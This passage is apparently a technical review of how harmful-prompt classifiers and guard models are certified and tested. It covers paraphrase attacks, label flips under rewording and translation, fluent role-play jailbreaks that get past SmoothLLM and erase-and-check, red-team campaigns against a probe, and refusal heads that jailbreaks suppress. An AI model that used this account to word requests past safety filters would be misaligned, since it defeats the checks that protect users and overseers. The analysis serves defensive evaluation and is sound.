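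To remove bad rewordings, Casadio and colleagues discarded those whose vectors pointed in a direction too far from the original's (a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less). With the smallest encoder, this removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions and 8% of its rewordings of medical ones. The filter slightly increased both the share of boxes that passed and the share of new rewordings inside them. However, it relies on the same encoder that produces the boxes, so it keeps a sentence with a different meaning if the encoder places that sentence next to the original.

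### The worst corner of a box

With a linear head, verifying a box takes no special program. Kezins and colleagues find the score at the worst corner with the rule that interval bound propagation uses for a linear layer. If coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest score is

b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

Let w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and let the box run from 0.5 to 2 in the first coordinate and from −1 to 1 in the second. The worst corner is (0.5, 1), where the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. This is above zero, so the head flags every point in the box. If the upper limit of the second coordinate rises to 2, the worst corner becomes (0.5, 2), where the score is −0.5, and the certificate fails. For a ball, the dual-norm formula gives the lowest score.

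Like Casadio and colleagues, Kezins and colleagues rotate the box to fit the data. They rotate the weights the same way, which leaves every score unchanged. Suppose three paraphrases have the representations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and score 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the head flags all three. The unrotated box runs from 1 to 3 in both coordinates, and its lowest score is −0.5, at the corner (1, 3). A box rotated by 45 degrees shrinks to the line segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3), where the lowest score is 1.5.

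For a linear head, the convex hull of the samples is easy to verify even though it is hard to compute. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the sample points, and its score is the same weighted average of their scores. The head therefore flags the whole hull exactly when it flags every sample, so running the classifier on the samples is enough to verify the hull. A box adds only the space between the hull and the box's corners, and the amount of space depends on how the box is rotated. If one axis of the box points along the head's weight vector w, the lowest score in the box equals the lowest score among the samples.

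In high dimensions, a box's corners can be very far from any prompt. Suppose 4,096 coordinates vary independently and contribute equally to the score. Among 10,000 prompts, the most extreme value in each coordinate is usually about four standard deviations from the average. The lowest-scoring prompt is also about four standard deviations below average. The worst corner combines the extremes of all 4,096 coordinates, so its score is about 250 standard deviations below average. A box can therefore fail at a point far from any text. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can turn a failing point back into a prompt.

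### Boxes for toxic prompts

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built regions from 10,000 toxic examples in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. For each classifier, they tried a single rotated box and several smaller boxes around clusters of similar representations. Every configuration failed verification for all three classifiers. They report only one result per classifier for the clustered boxes, so some individual boxes may have passed.

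They conclude that the classifiers have provable safety holes. The holes are real, but an ordinary test on the prompts used to build the boxes finds them without a proof, and also shows which texts the classifiers miss. When they ran the classifiers on those prompts, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. The lowest thresholds they considered were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. Each single box therefore contained at least one toxic prompt that the classifier had labelled benign, so it was certain to fail. For the clustered boxes, failure wasn't certain in advance, because the clustering method can leave unusual prompts out of every cluster.

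Even if a box had passed verification, it might not have been useful. Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 9,900 toxic prompts and tested them on 100 other toxic prompts and 100 benign ones. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the new toxic prompts, and clustering raised this to at most 28%. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but it also contained 44% of the benign prompts. If that box had passed, it would have proved that the classifier flags those benign prompts as toxic.

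Kezins and colleagues attribute the low figure for Llama to the model spreading its representations of harm widely, but the number of coordinates may explain much of the result. If new prompts come from the same population as the 9,900 examples, the chance that one falls outside their range in a given coordinate is 2 in 9,901. If the coordinates were also independent, about 86% of new prompts would fall inside the box for the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, close to the 83% they found. For Llama, which has 4,096, only about 44% would. Fitting the rotation to the same examples lowers the share further, because the box is then tightest in the directions where those examples happen to vary least.

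### A share of a fitted distribution

Kezins and colleagues also describe the toxic representations with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. A linear head turns a component with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ into a normal distribution of scores with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The certificate is the share of the whole mixture that scores above the threshold.

This example uses the same head, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and a mixture of two components. In both components, the coordinates are independent and have variances of 0.5 and 2, so the score has a variance of 4 × 0.5 + 2 = 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The first component has 70% of the weight and mean (1.5, 0.5), so its average score is 3, and 93.3% of it scores above zero. The second has 30% of the weight and mean (0.5, 0.5), so its average score is 1, and 69.1% of it scores above zero. The certified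 share is 0.7 × 93.3% + 0.3 × 69.1%, or about 86%.

This estimates how often the classifier catches a randomly drawn toxic prompt. It isn't a worst-case guarantee, because an attacker can search for a prompt in the remaining 14%. The estimate also depends on how well the mixture fits. For Llama, 10,000 examples were too few to estimate how all 4,096 coordinates vary together, so Kezins and colleagues treated the coordinates within each component as independent. This assumption can make the estimated variance of the score too large or too small. For example, with w = (2, −1) and a variance of 1 in each coordinate, the variance of the score is 5 if the coordinates are independent, 1.4 if their correlation is 0.9, and 8.6 if it is −0.9.

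The table compares the certified shares with the classifiers' results on the 100 toxic and 100 benign test prompts. The counts are calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall. For BERT and GPT-2, the higher threshold best balances catching toxic prompts and passing benign ones, and the lower threshold equals the lowest score of any toxic test prompt. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

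| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Certified share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 80% |

At the higher threshold, BERT flagged 86% of the toxic test prompts, but the share estimated from the mixture is 55%. The gap is too large to be chance in a random sample of 100. Either the test prompts are easier than the 10,000 examples, or the scores don't follow the fitted curve. Llama has a similar gap, with 100% flagged against an estimated 80%. Counting how many of the 10,000 examples score above the threshold would estimate the same share without assuming a distribution.

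BERT's certified share of 100% is rounded, since at least one of the examples behind it scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13. At that threshold, BERT also flags 59 of the 100 benign prompts, so it would block most harmless messages of this kind. Even Llama's false-alarm rate of 3 in 100 is 30 times the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues set. All the thresholds come from these 200 test prompts, and 100 benign prompts are far too few to set a threshold for a limit of one false alarm in a thousand.

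Neither the boxes nor the mixtures cover the encoder. If rewording a toxic prompt moves its representation outside the regions built from the 10,000 examples, the certificate doesn't apply. Kezins and colleagues built their regions only from toxic text, so other categories of harm, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon, have no certificate even if the classifier would flag them.

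## Bound the failure rate on paraphrases by sampling

"How can I poison someone without getting caught?" and "Which toxin kills a person and leaves no trace?" are requests for the same thing but have no words in common. Turning the first into the second takes nine word edits. A certificate with a radius of nine edits would cover this rewording, but it would also cover every other text of up to nine words, so the classifier would have to flag "What is the capital of France?" as well. Yet a single edit can reverse a request, as adding "not" did to the question about mixing cleaning products.

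No edit radius can include all paraphrases of a prompt while excluding edits that reverse its meaning. A region around the prompt's representation doesn't solve this, because nobody can prove that all paraphrases fall inside it. The defender can instead check every paraphrase on a declared list, or sample paraphrases at random and bound the share that the classifier misses.

### Check a declared list

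As with single token edits, the defender can run the classifier on every entry. This gives a proof that covers only the listed texts.

Koomullil builds certificates for search systems from such lists. For each query, the operator lists edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it. The certificate records R_inv, the largest distance that any listed meaning-preserving edit moves the query's embedding. Because all embeddings have length 1, none of these edits can change the query's similarity to any document by more than R_inv. Adding rewordings to the list can never lower R_inv, so an auditor can't make the guarantee look stronger by extending the list. R_inv is useful for search because one distance covers every document in the collection. A harmful-prompt classifier has only one linear head, so checking the label of each listed text is simpler and exact.

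The second list rules out trivial successes. An encoder that gives every text the same vector has an R_inv of zero, and a classifier that flags everything passes any list of harmful rewordings. Koomullil therefore adds a separate test that requires every meaning-changing edit to move the embedding farther than every meaning-preserving one.

General-purpose encoders often fail this test on short texts, and direct harmful requests are usually short. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits of each of 209 short questions, and three language models checked them. The two encoders passed on 30% and 20% of the questions, compared with 100% and 98% of 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens. Koomullil attributes the failures to the encoders representing short questions mainly by their surface form, so that a thorough paraphrase can move the embedding farther than an added "not".

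As with token edits, a classifier can fail a distance test and still label every text correctly. The defender can therefore check the labels instead, requiring the classifier to flag harmful rewordings and pass edits that make the request harmless.

### Bound the miss rate for one generator

To say anything about unlisted wordings, the defender can sample paraphrases from a generator, such as a language model with a fixed instruction and fixed settings. Let θ be the probability that the classifier misses a paraphrase from this generator. The probability that n independent paraphrases contain no miss is

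(1 − θ)ⁿ.

If θ is 1%, the probability that 300 paraphrases contain no miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A higher θ makes this less likely. After 300 paraphrases without a miss, the defender can therefore say with 95% confidence that θ is below 1%. For n paraphrases without a miss, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Getting the bound below 0.1% takes 2,995 paraphrases without a miss.

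One miss among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The defender also has to fix the sample size in advance, since stopping as soon as the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

The bound's scope depends on how the defender samples. Testing 300 paraphrases of one request bounds the miss rate for that request, while testing one paraphrase each of 300 randomly chosen requests bounds the average miss rate over such requests. Ten paraphrases each of 30 requests do not count as 300 independent observations. If the classifier treats all ten paraphrases of a request alike, there are only 30 observations, and finding no misses bounds the average miss rate at 9.5%.

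The bound also holds only for the generator that produced the paraphrases. A model that rewrites requests as polite questions may never produce a riddle that calls hydrochloric acid "winter's breath", so sampling more of its paraphrases won't show how often the classifier misses such riddles. If the paraphrases are filtered, the bound covers only the kind that pass the filter. A judge that discards unusual wordings because it can't tell whether they kept the meaning may discard the ones that the classifier would miss.

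### An attacker can try again

A miss rate of 1% gives little protection against someone who can keep rewording. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 300 attempts, the attacker's chance of success is 95%. Limiting that chance to 5% over 100 attempts requires a miss rate of at most 0.051%. To prove the rate is that low, the defender must test 5,841 paraphrases without a miss, about 58 for every attempt the attacker can make.

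Real attackers may need fewer attempts, because they can learn from each refusal or switch to a better generator. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gives an idea of how much wording can matter, although it tests language models' answers rather than classifiers. It used a set of five paraphrases for each dual-use request, meaning one that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. On average, models answered some paraphrases safely and others unsafely in 25% of these sets.

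At a miss rate of 1%, the classifier blocks an average of 99 rewordings before the first one passes, so an operator can detect repeated attempts and limit accounts that trigger many flags. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a whole batch of incoming prompts differs from benign traffic. This is hard because attacks make up only a small share of the batch.

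### Label flips in guard models

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured how often paraphrasing changes the labels of six open guard models. The guards scored answers, rather than prompts, from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrased the answers and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have a different meaning. The table gives the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase moved the score across the 0.5 threshold.

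| Guard model | Original score up to 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The first column suggests that about half of the answers confidently labelled unsafe have a paraphrase that passes, but this figure may come from very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many answers each band holds, and the unrounded percentages fit small counts, since 5 out of 14 gives 35.71% and 17 out of 32 gives 53.12%. If the 35.71% band did hold only 14 answers, its 95% confidence interval would run from 13% to 65%. The band of confidently safe answers must be much larger, because a rate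 of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 answers.

These rates also depend on the number of paraphrases, because an answer counts as flipped if even one paraphrase changes its label. If each paraphrase independently had a 10% chance of flipping the label, 41% of answers would count as flipped with five paraphrases and 65% with ten.

Some flips may be corrections. When a guard labels few answers unsafe, some of those may be harmless answers that it mislabeled because of their wording, and a paraphrase then corrects the label. Other flips may reflect a change in meaning. One published pair rewords "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which raises the score from 0.21 to 0.90, but the second sentence allows authorized people in. On a standard set of sentence pairs, human raters found only 64% of the pairs that the Qwen judge accepted to be close in meaning. Requiring 98%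 confidence from the judge raised this to 92%, but the judge then accepted only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. The training needs no human labels. It computes a target score for each set of paraphrases and penalises the scores' average distance from that target. Using the mean or median as the target pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy, so they chose a target that depends on the shape of the distribution. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th if the distribution is symmetric.

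The average flip rate over the three bands fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, and accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled answers rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. But the band average can fall even when no labels change. Temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a constant, moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so labels stay the same. It still lowered the average for the smaller ShieldGemma from 35.0% to 1.0% by moving answers between bands.

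Splitting the original answers at the threshold itself avoids this problem:

| Guard model | Flips from "unsafe", before / after training | Flips from "safe", before / after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% / 50.0% | 0.5% / 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% / 36.8% | 1.3% / 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% / 65.4% | 1.5% / 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% / 46.8% | 4.3% / 3.6% |
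| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% / 35.7% | 1.1% / 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% / 33.8% | 0.8% / 3.6% |

Training reduced flips from "unsafe" to "safe" for every guard, but between a third and two thirds of the answers labelled "unsafe" still had a paraphrase that passed. Flips from "safe" to "unsafe" became more common for five of the six guards. For the larger Llama Guard, the rate of flips from "unsafe" fell by 9 points and the rate of flips from "safe" rose by about 1 point. There were more than nine "safe" answers for every "unsafe" one, so if the two groups stayed the same size, the total number of flips would have gone up.

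Consistency is also only useful if the shared label is right. If a guard flags just a few paraphrases of a harmful answer, the 75th-percentile target trains it to pass those as well. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) gives an extreme example from medical image analysis, in which one model changed its answer for only 1.5% of cases when the question was reworded. The paper still classed 98.5% of that model's cases as dangerous because the stable answers did not depend on the image.

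### A placebo for rewording

A classifier's label can also flip when the wording hasn't changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured this with a placebo that only added a trailing space and collapsed double spaces. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, using 1,220 labelled actions. They changed only the user's instruction, not the action, the history or the correct label. Besides the placebo, they also tried six English rewordings of each instruction and translations into five languages.

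| Guard | Placebo | Human rewording in English | Turkish translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| TS-Guard | 4.5% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 1.6% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

GLM 5.2 and TS-Guard flip about equally often after a human rewording, but GLM 5.2 flips nearly as often under the placebo, so the new wording explains very few of its flips. Averaged over the six rewordings, no general-purpose guard exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 percentage points. ShieldAgent, a guard trained to judge agents' actions, exceeded its rate by 3.5 points. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) likewise compares the effect of a change with the ordinary variation in a language model's outputs.

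Translation had larger effects. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average excess over the placebo ranged from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. The share of unsafe actions that Nemotron Nano 9B caught fell by 7.4 points in Amharic.

Subtracting the placebo rate isolates the effect of wording, but an attacker can benefit from a flip whatever its cause. A security assessment therefore also needs the raw rate at which unsafe cases pass. GLM 5.2 caught 99.7% of unsafe actions, so most of its many random flips must have been on safe actions.

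The harmful actions stayed exactly the same when the instructions were reworded, so the small effects of English rewording don't show that guards recognise reworded harmful requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same 3,660 verdicts with the original instructions as with no instructions at all, so it could hardly react to a rewording. The averages also hide large effects on single instructions. One Turkish translation raised the share of actions that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow because there were only 58 different instructions.

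### A permutation test that controls false alarms

In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi uses paraphrases to limit false alarms. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that if a prompt is benign, every ordering of its score and its paraphrases' scores is equally likely. With 19 paraphrases and no ties, a benign prompt has a 1/20 chance of scoring highest. Flagging a prompt only when it outscores all its paraphrases gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, however poor the classifier is. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the same rank argument to test whether a model has seen a dataset in its original order.

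To get down to the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues set, such a test would need 999 paraphrases of every prompt.

Punjabi audited five production classifiers on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from two collections that test for unnecessary refusals. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged 5% to 92% of the paraphrases. Calibration brought these false-alarm rates to 11–23%, but it also lowered detection of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers detected only 10–14% of those requests after calibration, so they flagged harmful requests about as rarely as harmless ones.

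A test that compares a prompt with its own rewordings makes this loss likely. Suppose a harmful prompt scores 0.98 and its 19 paraphrases score between 0.97 and 0.99. The prompt doesn't stand out among them, so the test passes it, even though the classifier gives all 20 texts high harm scores. If harmful prompts are exchangeable with their paraphrases too, the test detects only 5% of them.

Comparing each input with other people's legitimate inputs avoids this loss. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses legitimate emails to set the threshold for a phishing filter. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, while the share of phishing emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

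The guarantee on false alarms depends on the exchangeability assumption. A person writes the original prompt and a generator typically writes the paraphrases, so a classifier that reacts to style may score them differently. Punjabi's data suggest that this happens. Under exchangeability, the ranks of the benign prompts should be uniform, but the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and a uniform one (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) was 0.13 to 0.28. With 150 independent prompts, chance produces a gap above about 0.11 less than 5% of the time. Ties between scores could explain part of the difference.

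A defender could apply the method in reverse, choosing a threshold that 95% of a sample of harmful prompts exceed. This would limit missed attacks to about 5% if future attacks were exchangeable with the sample. But attackers, unlike ordinary users, choose their wording to violate that assumption.

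## Test the classifier on attacks unlike its training data

A certificate covers the texts or representations around a harmful prompt that the classifier already flags. A new kind of jailbreak may not be near any such prompt. Suppose a defender certifies a 15-token request against up to six token edits. A 400-token role-play prompt that asks for the same information is at least 385 edits away, because each edit adds at most one token. The defender can't certify the role-play prompt before someone writes it, and if the classifier labels it benign, the defender has no correct decision to certify.

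Certified accuracy has the same limit because it describes only one set of test prompts. A classifier with 90% certified accuracy on direct requests could detect every role-play prompt or none. However, a linear classifier has a guarantee that covers a population of prompts, including ones that differ from the training data.

### A bound on the average loss

The guarantee measures the difference between two populations by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the share of the probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves, so moving 10% of the probability a distance of 2 takes 0.2 units of work.

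Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, used this distance to train classifiers against shifts in the data. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the largest expected loss over all distributions within distance ε of the training data is

average training loss + ε‖w‖_q.

The penalty is the one from Xu and colleagues' result on norm penalties, but this formula also holds when the training data are separable.

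An adversary can get arbitrarily close to this maximum by moving a tiny share of the probability very far. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives the general theorem for convex losses, with the steepest slope of the loss in place of ‖w‖_q.

The equality holds under three conditions. Each move must count against the adversary's limit in proportion to its distance, measured in the norm whose dual appears in the formula. The adversary may move representations but not change their labels. Every vector must count as a possible representation. If a pipeline scales all vectors to length 1, the last condition fails and the formula is only an upper bound, because no vector can move very far.

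The head with w = (3, 4) has a weight vector of Euclidean norm 5. If four harmful training prompts score 0.8, 10, 15 and 24.2, only the first has a positive hinge loss, 0.2, so the average loss is 0.05. For distributions within ε = 0.1 of these four prompts, the worst expected loss is 0.05 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.55. A missed prompt has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the classifier misses at most 55% of the prompts from any such distribution. At ε = 0.19, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

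Counting misses directly gives a better bound. The four prompts lie 0.16, 2, 3 and 4.84 from the boundary, and moving the nearest ones first causes the most misses. If the average movement allowed, ε, is 0.1, the total is 0.4. Moving the first prompt to the boundary uses 0.16, and the remaining 0.24 is enough to move 12% of the second prompt's probability there. The classifier therefore misses at most 1.12 out of 4, or 28%. The bound reaches 100% only when ε reaches 2.5, the average distance to the boundary. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also bound the error rate of a fixed classifier, using linear programs.

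The population must contain only harmful prompts, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, which keeps ε small even when they are far from the training data. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to a new attack and lies at a distance of 3 from the training data, ε is 0.003 and the hinge bound rises by 0.015. The classifier could miss all of those attacks without violating the bound, since they make up 0.1% of the traffic. Among harmful prompts alone, ε could be as large as 3 for the same attack, and neither bound would guarantee anything.

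### Why ε is unknown

Statistical theory offers ways to choose ε, but they account only for the difference between a finite training set and the population it came from. They assume that future prompts come from the same population, and a new attack breaks this assumption.

Covering even the sampling error can take an enormous amount of data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a result that the distance between the sample and the population shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of coordinates and N is the number of training examples. With 4,096 coordinates, halving that distance would take 2⁴⁰⁹⁷ times as many prompts. They also prove that a much smaller ε is enough to bound the expected loss if the weights are limited, but this bound still assumes that new prompts come from the same population as the training prompts.

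To estimate ε for a new attack, a defender needs a sample of its prompts. But with that sample, they can run the classifier and count the misses, which is simpler and more informative than calculating the bound. The practical question for unfamiliar attacks is therefore how well classifiers and defences do on prompts their developers did not plan for.

### Fluent jailbreaks against certified defences

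In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested existing defences on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts. They collected most of them from more than 40 public sources, such as forums and code repositories, and wrote some themselves. The prompts use role play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios instead of strings of gibberish. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer from each of six open models.

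| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1, 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6, 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% |

These results are consistent with both theorems, because the prompts don't meet the theorems' conditions. Both theorems assume the adversarial text is confined to a limited part of the prompt. Erase-and-check needs a harmful request that the filter flags on its own, followed by a short addition. In a role-play prompt, the framing can run through the whole text, so no single cut leaves a plain request behind. The audit used suffix mode, which erases only from the end and leaves any framing at the start in place. The success rate was identical whether the audit erased up to 10%, 30%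 or 50% of the prompt (about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average).

SmoothLLM's guarantee applies only if the attack suffix stops working once k of its characters have changed. A role-play prompt keeps most of its meaning with 10% of its characters changed. If breaking the jailbreak takes more character changes than SmoothLLM makes in each copy, the probability α that a copy fails to jailbreak the model is zero, and the majority vote adds no protection, however many copies are used.

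Pratap and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter, but its perplexity test never fired, because these prompts read like ordinary prose.

The audit is much less informative about how much each defence helps or harms. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so a defence could not improve their results. Across the other two, the success rate was 40% without a defence, 43.5% with SmoothLLM and 31.5% with erase-and-check. The 8.5-point drop with erase-and-check could be chance (p ≈ 0.08 if all 200 cases in each condition are independent), but the overall mean does not show it.

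The mean hides this because attacks on the other four models succeeded 16 times with erase-and-check and never without it. A filter can only block prompts, so it can't make a model answer one that the model would have refused. Those 16 cases must have another cause, such as variation between runs, mistakes in judging the answers or a fault in the set-up. With so much noise, we can learn very little from the differences between the three means. Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM may also be noise. Pratap and colleagues report p ≈ 0.03 for it, but they compared 30 combinations of model and defence, and about one in 30 would look that extreme by chance.

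The judge was Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the guard models whose labels often flipped in Pinneri and Louizos's paraphrase tests. Three people checked only a subset of its verdicts.

In the erase-and-check results, every shortened version of the prompt counted as unsafe in 283 of the 1,800 runs, yet the paper lists 91 of these runs as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the version, Kumar and colleagues' method would have blocked all 283, and the attack success rate would have been about 8.1% instead of 13.2%. But nobody adapted the prompts to the defences, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

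### A linear probe on new red-teamers' attacks

Cunningham and colleagues report much better results for a linear probe. They trained it on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these exchanges had been used to train any classifier. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. A fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 did only slightly better, and a smaller fine-tuned model did worse.

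Two changes to the training were important. First, the probe averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd token can't trigger a refusal. Second, the training loss gives the most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. Without this weighting, training would push up the scores for the harmless opening of any exchange that later becomes harmful. Both changes keep the probe linear, because an average of linear scores is the linear score of the average activation. The dual-norm formula therefore still gives the probe's exact radius in activation space, but no certificate implies the 1.4%, which was measured.

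The attacks came from red-teamers who were new to the classifier, but the subject was the same as in training, and different red-teamers may have found similar tricks. The exchanges were also recordings, so nobody was trying to get past this particular probe. The probe used the model's answers as well as the prompts, so the result does not carry over to a classifier that uses only prompts. Cunningham and colleagues add that they may have underestimated the attacks' success rate, because they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged any point in the answer.

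The 0.1% refusal rate also depends on the traffic. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did, so a chemist would probably see more false alarms than the WildChat figure suggests.

A live test lets attackers adapt. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the production system, which combines a probe with a second classifier. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An older system without a probe had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average. If the attempts were independent, there would still be a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably more robust, but the counts are too small to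 confirm it.

These rates measure how much effort it takes to find an attack, not how often an attack works once someone has found it. They also depend on who is searching for attacks. Participants in the paid red-teaming programme found no jailbreak that made an intermediate version of the system answer all the target questions in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

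### Signs of harm that survive a jailbreak

A probe could recognise unfamiliar jailbreaks if a successful attack left a trace of the harmful request in the model's activations. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for such traces in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They compared activations for benign requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbreak versions of the same requests, which it answered.

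They computed a "refusal direction", the difference between a middle layer's average activations for harmful and benign requests. They then measured how much each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, contributed to this direction. Under attack, about 20 heads in each model, mostly in the early layers, contributed less than they did for the plain request. Another 17 heads in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more.

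The weakened heads matter for refusal. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of them, Llama-3-8B went from answering almost none of the harmful requests to answering 95%. Suppressing 21 random heads raised the figure to only 4%. An attack can therefore turn off refusal by affecting a few heads while other parts of the network still respond to the harmful content.

However, the refusal signal is weaker during a successful jailbreak. Its average strength in the middle layers was 56% of its strength for plain harmful requests in Llama-2, and 72% in Llama-3. A probe with a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms could miss the weaker signal.

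Yin and colleagues built a detector that picks out activations that differ between harmful and benign prompts and combines the strongest. It needs labelled examples but no gradient training. They tested it on ten datasets using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The detector's weighted average was 0.888 with Llama-3-8B and 0.752 with Llama-2-7B. WildGuard, a guard model trained for the task, averaged 0.880. On SALAD-Bench, one of the collections of adversarial prompts, the detector's score ranged from 0.649 with Llama-2-7B to 0.986 with Qwen-14B. Half the prompts in each dataset were benign, so these scores do not measure how many attacks the detector would catch at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

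The evidence for persistence comes from a small, selected group of attacks. Out of about 10,000 attack prompts, only 176 for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B succeeded where the plain request had failed. They came from known methods such as GCG and PAIR, which are designed to get a harmful answer, not to remove the signal that a detector uses. An attacker who knows about the detector has reason to remove that signal too. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, appended text alone defeated the averaging probe.

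### From one dataset to another

In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) tested a larger change in the data. They fine-tuned a sentence encoder on one dataset, trained a linear head on its vectors, and applied both to other datasets without adjustment. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain direct and adversarial prompts. BeaverTails contains questions paired with answers, and TomGibbs contains requests disguised with word-substitution ciphers.

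On new examples from the same dataset, the linear head was right 82% to 96% of the time. Over all 12 transfers between datasets, it averaged 70.3% accuracy, missing 16.7% of the harmful inputs and flagging 47.3% of the benign ones. The table gives six of the transfers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Harmful inputs missed | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | TomGibbs | 77.6% | 11.4% | 41.5% |
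| WildGuardMix | BeaverTails | 68.3% | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | 58.3% | 37.2% | 47.3% |
| BeaverTails | WildJailbreak | 68.4% | 44.0% | 18.3% |
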